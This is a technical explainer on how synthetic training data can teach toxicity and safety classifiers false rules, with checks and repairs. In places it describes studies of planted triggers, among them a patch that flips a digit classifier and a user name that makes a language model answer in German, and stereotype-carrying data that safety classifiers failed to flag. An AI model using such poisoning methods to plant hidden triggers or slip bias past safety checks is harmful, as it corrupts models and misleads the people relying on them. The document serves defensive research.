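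Suppose most training comments with the word "lesbian" are toxic and hardly any end with a full stop. Developers then add 200 harmless sentences that contain the word and end with a full stop. The classifier can fit both the comments and the added sentences by treating "lesbian" as toxic unless the text ends with a full stop. It would still flag the real comment "my lesbian aunt drove the number 12", which has no full stop, and it would now miss an insult that contains the word and ends with one. Testing on new sentences from the same generator would not reveal the first error, because those sentences also end with a full stop.

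### How ordinary data can strengthen a false rule

Ordinary data, such as the original comments, can strengthen such a rule as well as dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

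Without ordinary images of 0 to 4, the network can connect the false label with the shapes of those digits. The ordinary images rule this out and leave the patch as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the rule tied to the mark is:

L = 1 / (1 + c / n_p + c / (a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the mark, n_c is the number of contrasting examples without it, and q (from 0 to 1) measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other in other respects. The constants stand for how strongly training resists connecting the label with the task (a) and with the mark (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 marked examples, L is 0.03 without contrasting examples and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones.

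Neutral-context examples can work like the patched digits. They combine a group's name with a mark left by the generator and the label "harmless", while many of the original comments combine the same name with no mark and the label "toxic". A classifier can't use the name to tell these added sentences from the toxic comments. It can use their content or the mark, and the mark may be easier to learn. Clarke and colleagues planted their marks on purpose and did not test toxicity classifiers, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

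Because the false rule may appear only after mixing, developers have to test the classifier trained on the full mixture. Removing the mark should help. In another of the experiments, a language model learned to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. When the researchers removed the names from all the training examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried. They suggest standardising source-specific features before mixing data, but they have not tested this as a fix.

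The table lists the main causes of new errors.

| Cause | What the classifier may learn | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and punctuation | Texts that end with a full stop are harmless. | Predict the labels from length and punctuation alone. | Match both across labels. |
| Repeated wording | A stock phrase decides the label. | Count the labels of texts that share a phrase. | Use the phrase with both labels. |
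| Generator's style | Polite, tidy text is harmless. | Train a model to tell added text from real text. | Use several generators, each for both labels. |
| Wrong labels | Some hostile statements are harmless. | Train on one half of the data and score the other. | Relabel or remove the sentences. |
| Incoherent swaps | Differences between groups never matter. | Have people read a sample. | Filter the swaps or rewrite whole sentences. |
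| Edits that remove the group's name | The name is a sign of hate. | Count the names in both versions. | Mix several kinds of edit. |
| Only harmless examples about a group | Abuse of the group is harmless. | Track false negatives by group. | Add harmful examples about the group. |

### Length and punctuation

Markov and colleagues found that full stops contributed to scores in OpenAI's moderation model, and that the "#" sign raised hate scores, probably because of hateful tweets in the training data. Neither error is known to come from synthetic data. OpenAI's repair included synthetic data and a better balance of text from different academic datasets.

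Synthetic data could easily cause the same kind of error. Language models tend to write complete sentences with full stops and without hashtags. If developers add thousands of these sentences as harmless examples, the classifier learns to treat a full stop as a sign of harmless text. It also still treats "#" as a sign of hate, because the new sentences don't weaken that link.

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 comments that name a group, half of them harmful. Of these comments, 300 end with a full stop, and half of those 300 are harmful. If developers add 400 harmless sentences that all end with a full stop, the harmful share falls to 150 / 700 = 21% among texts with a final full stop but stays at 50% among the rest. If developers remove the full stop from 280 of the new sentences, so that 30% keep it as in the real comments, the harmful share is 36% both with and without a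 final full stop.

To check whether the new sentences have linked superficial features to the labels, developers can train a small model using only each text's length and its counts of capital letters, punctuation marks and hashtags. If this model predicts the labels better after the new sentences are added, they have introduced an artefact in one or more of these features. Developers can then test whether the toxicity classifier uses such a feature by adding it to real comments or removing it, and comparing the scores.

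### Repeated wording

Templates repeat whole phrases, and a classifier can learn the phrase. Markov and colleagues warn that with unbalanced data, a model can react to anything in the form "X is hateful". Harmless templates can instead make a classifier miss hateful text. After hundreds of sentences such as "I am a [group] person", it may let through "I am a person who wants them all gone" because of how the sentence begins. The repetition does not have to be word for word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes language models that rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area.

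A simple check is to list the most common two- and three-word phrases in the added data and calculate what share of the texts containing each one are harmful. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies this check to a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the original training data, every example with the phrase "nobody is" had the same label. In a generated contrast set, exactly half of the examples with that phrase had that label.

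That repair created a new imbalance because the generated examples covered only two of the three labels, which reduced the third label's share of the combined set to one-sixth. Developers therefore need to recount the labels and the other features after balancing one feature.

Phrase counts also miss patterns that no one thought to count. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes recurring surface patterns that the task does not require. It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test that a computer can run on every text, such as whether a comment starts with a greeting and contains no commas. A different language model then edits texts so that developers can check whether the pattern itself affects the classifier's decision.

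### The generator's style

People can often recognise machine-written text, which suggests that classifiers can too. In *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, Casula (2024) had two experts judge 500 posts, three-quarters of which were paraphrases by language models. The experts identified the source correctly for 88% of the posts, while always answering "machine" would have scored 75%. For *PersonaHate*, annotators mistook 59% of the generated texts for human writing, but even such texts can contain patterns that a classifier picks up.

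Rewriting can also change which words are associated with each label. In one of Casula's experiments, a language model changed how formal the posts were. The words most typical of abuse were mostly insults and swear words in the original posts, but included "hey", "dude", "yo" and "gonna" in the rewritten ones. A classifier that learned these words could flag a friendly greeting. This problem did not show up in the usual scores. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts did about as well on the original dataset as those trained on the original posts, and better on a second dataset, where their F1 score for abuse was 0.38, compared with 0.26.

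In another set of paraphrases, generated by Llama 2, the words most typical of hate included "respectful", "offensive" and "derogatory". These words probably come from outputs that refused the task or commented on the original post instead of paraphrasing it, since annotators found that Llama 2 failed to follow the instruction in 14% of the cases they checked. Such outputs kept the original post's hate label.

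In other datasets, refusals are almost always labelled harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited training data for classifiers that judge whether chatbots' answers are harmful. One dataset, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. This happens because developers often take harmless answers from models trained to refuse, and harmful answers from models without such training. Classifiers trained on these datasets sometimes miss harmful answers that also contain words of refusal.

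Classifiers trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, were much less affected. Its developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that did more than refuse, for example by explaining the harm or offering other help. This comparison is only suggestive because the classifiers differ in more than their data, but it supports using several styles for each label. In classifiers that were already trained, Feng and colleagues reduced the error by about 79% on average by switching off a small share of the internal components.

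Using several generators still leaves a link between generator and label if they produce different proportions of harmful text. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same prompts. Automatic judges labelled 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's texts hateful, compared with 18.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The researchers then balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, but this does not remove the link. If they sampled at random within each label, their published counts imply that about 19% of the three commercial models' texts in the balanced set are hateful, compared with half of the whole set. Balancing the labels within each generator as well would remove the link.

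Zhang and colleagues removed some of the marks by deleting characters' names, stage directions, one model's written-out reasoning and the quotation marks around the texts. They also searched for disclaimers and other partial refusals, which made up 14.0% of Claude's outputs and 0.1% of Gemini's.

Developers can look for the remaining marks by training a model to tell added sentences from real ones:

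1. Collect real and added sentences that are harmless, name the same groups and have similar lengths.
2. Train a small classifier on part of them to predict the source.
3. Calculate its AUC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot tell the sources apart, and a value near 1.0 means that the added sentences have clear marks.
4. Rewrite real toxic comments in the generator's style, have people confirm that they are still toxic, and see whether the toxicity classifier now gives them lower scores.

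The last step matters because the toxicity classifier may not use a mark that another model can detect. If the scores fall, developers can train on some of the rewritten toxic comments, so that the generator's style occurs with both labels, and keep the rest for testing.

Domain-adversarial training, which OpenAI used to make its model represent public and production text similarly, could also reduce the difference between generated and real text. Once OpenAI had labelled production samples, the method raised the AUPRC for extremely graphic violence from 0.443 to 0.533 but lowered it for hate from 0.843 to 0.818. Neutral-context examples are all harmless, so matching them to real comments that include toxic ones could also blur the difference between harmless and toxic text. Developers should therefore match them only to real harmless comments.

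### Wrong labels and hidden stereotypes

Generators often fail to make a hateful sentence harmless, and large amounts of such noisy data can make a classifier worse. To find wrong labels in its training data, OpenAI regularly splits the data into two parts, trains a model on each and has it score the other part. The team lists the examples where a model disagrees with the existing label. Auditors read a random sample from the list, and if more than 30% of the sample is mislabelled, annotators label the whole list again.

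When the data include neutral-context examples, this method can list good examples as suspected errors because they contradict the old bias, so auditors should not treat disagreement as proof of an error. The method can also miss real errors. If the generator makes the same mistake throughout, such as treating polite contempt as harmless, both halves of the data contain it, and the two models will agree with the wrong labels. People can find that kind of error only by reading a random sample of the added sentences.

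To check its annotators' labels, OpenAI's team audits two sets of samples for each category: ten that annotators labelled undesired, and ten that the model gives a probability above 50% of being undesired. The first set reveals the annotators' false alarms, and the second gives an idea of what they missed. A random sample would be less informative because most texts are harmless, so agreement would be high even if annotators missed most of the harmful ones.

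*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes how ordinary-looking text can pass on a stereotype to a model that trains on it, even when no single sentence shows the harm. It tested two safety classifiers on four sets of 3,700 pieces of creative writing and one set of 15,448 pieces of code, all built to carry a stereotype in this way. The classifiers flagged a few stories for violence or sexual themes, but did not flag any sample for the stereotype.

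The researchers injected that bias deliberately, but a generator could produce a milder version by accident. If most of the added sentences about one group are about cleaning jobs and most of those about another are about universities, each sentence can be harmless while the set as a whole is stereotyped. Developers can check for this by hiding the group's name and training a model to predict it from the rest of the sentence. If the predictions are much more accurate than chance, the developers should generate sentences about every group in every setting.

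### Swaps that make no sense

Swapping group names can produce sentences that no one would write, or sentences that no longer fit their original label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared different ways of choosing swaps. They trained classifiers with a penalty for scoring a post and its swapped versions differently. The table gives results for posts from Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The spread is the standard deviation of the false positive rate across groups, in percentage points, on harmless sentences from the *New York Times*.

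| Swaps used for the penalty | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Groups of the same category | 62.1 | 80.3 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Random words | 66.5 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Any group, harmless posts only | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Swaps that pass the GPT-2 filter | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On Gab, every method except the GPT-2 filter lowered the F1 score. Even swaps within a category, such as one religion for another, lowered it by 11 points. The spread of only 0.2 with these swaps is not much of a success, since a classifier that flags almost nothing would also treat all groups alike. On Stormfront, replacing the group's name with a random word raised the F1 score by two points, so meaningless swaps are not always harmful. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on their own data.

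The same problem affects language models. Training them on plain gender swaps can make them worse at modelling ordinary language. Parihar and colleagues attribute this partly to oversimplified sentences that differ from the text the models were first trained on.

### Edits that raise false positives

Label-flipping edits are meant to teach a classifier what makes a text harmful, but they can also make it flag more harmless texts about groups, which is the error developers want to correct. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen and colleagues trained BERT and a simpler word-count model to detect sexism and hate speech. They trained one version of each model on original texts only and another on a mix of original and edited texts. Edits made up about half of the mixed training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where all the edits were sexist texts that people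 had rewritten to be harmless.

The researchers tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on posts from other datasets that contained gendered words or identity terms. The table gives BERT's results, first without the edits and then with them.

| Task and test | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, posts | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
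| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

Across both kinds of classifier, the edits improved macro-F1 and reduced missed abuse in all eight comparisons, but raised the false positive rate in seven.

Part of the increase came from BERT flagging more posts overall, whether or not they were sexist. The share of posts it flagged as sexist rose from about 27% to 53%. BERT also got better at telling sexist posts from non-sexist ones, since the share of sexist posts it caught rose by more than the false positive rate. With a higher threshold, a site might keep some of the gain with fewer false positives, but Sen and colleagues did not report results at matched thresholds.

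The F1 score overstates how well the classifier would work on a real site, because 53% of the test posts were sexist. If 5% of 10,000 comments with gendered words were sexist, then at the same error rates the classifier would catch 155 more sexist comments but flag 1,995 more harmless ones, or about 13 extra false positives for every extra catch.

HateCheck was the exception for BERT's hate speech classifier. Sen and colleagues found many positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", among the sentences that only the version trained without edits got wrong. More than half of the hate speech edits had changed words that express feeling, which probably taught BERT to recognise such statements. The test may also have been easier than usual because some researchers had worked on both the training data and HateCheck.

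Edits that remove a group's name can also make a classifier treat the name as a stronger sign of harm. Sen and colleagues trained further classifiers on data that included 20% edited examples. Those whose edited examples changed only identity words had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds, such as added negations, lowered the rate without lowering the F1 score.

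On test posts from the original sexism dataset, BERT's false positive rate was 29% with identity-word edits alone and 25% with the mixture. For hate speech, the rates were 8% and 2%, but that test had only about 40 harmless posts, so the difference is just two posts.

Before training, developers can count how often each group's name appears in the harmful and harmless versions of the pairs. If "women" appears in 400 harmful versions and only 150 harmless ones, they can replace some pairs with ones that keep the word in both versions, or add about 250 neutral-context examples that contain it.

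### Harmful text that the classifier now misses

Neutral-context examples can lower the scores of text about a group so far that the classifier misses abuse. A classifier trained on many variations of "The lesbian couple next door grow tomatoes" may also let through "The lesbian couple next door should be driven out". This error would not raise the false positive rate, which measures only how often harmless text is flagged.

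An overall false negative rate can hide such a loss. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 missed 19.4% of all hateful texts on a machine-written benchmark, but 14.9% of those about religion and 27.0% of those about sexuality. These gaps did not come from neutral-context examples, but a retrained classifier could have similar gaps even if its overall rate has not changed.

The harmful test texts for each group should include mild and implicit hostility as well as slurs, because a classifier can still detect slurs after it has stopped detecting other hostility. Some of the texts should also be in the generator's style, to check whether that style now causes the classifier to label harmful text as harmless.

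With 200 harmful texts for a group and a false negative rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a small change. Comparing the old and retrained classifiers' decisions on the same texts is more sensitive. For example, the retrained classifier might miss 18 texts that the old one caught and catch 6 that the old one missed. If both were equally likely to miss a harmful text, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

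If the retrained classifier misses abuse of a group that it used to catch, developers can add harmful sentences that match the neutral ones in setting, length and style, so that only the hostility separates the two labels. They can also remove some of the neutral examples and retrain. It helps to decide before training how large an increase in missed abuse they would accept for any one group, because they may be tempted to overlook the increase if false positives fall sharply.
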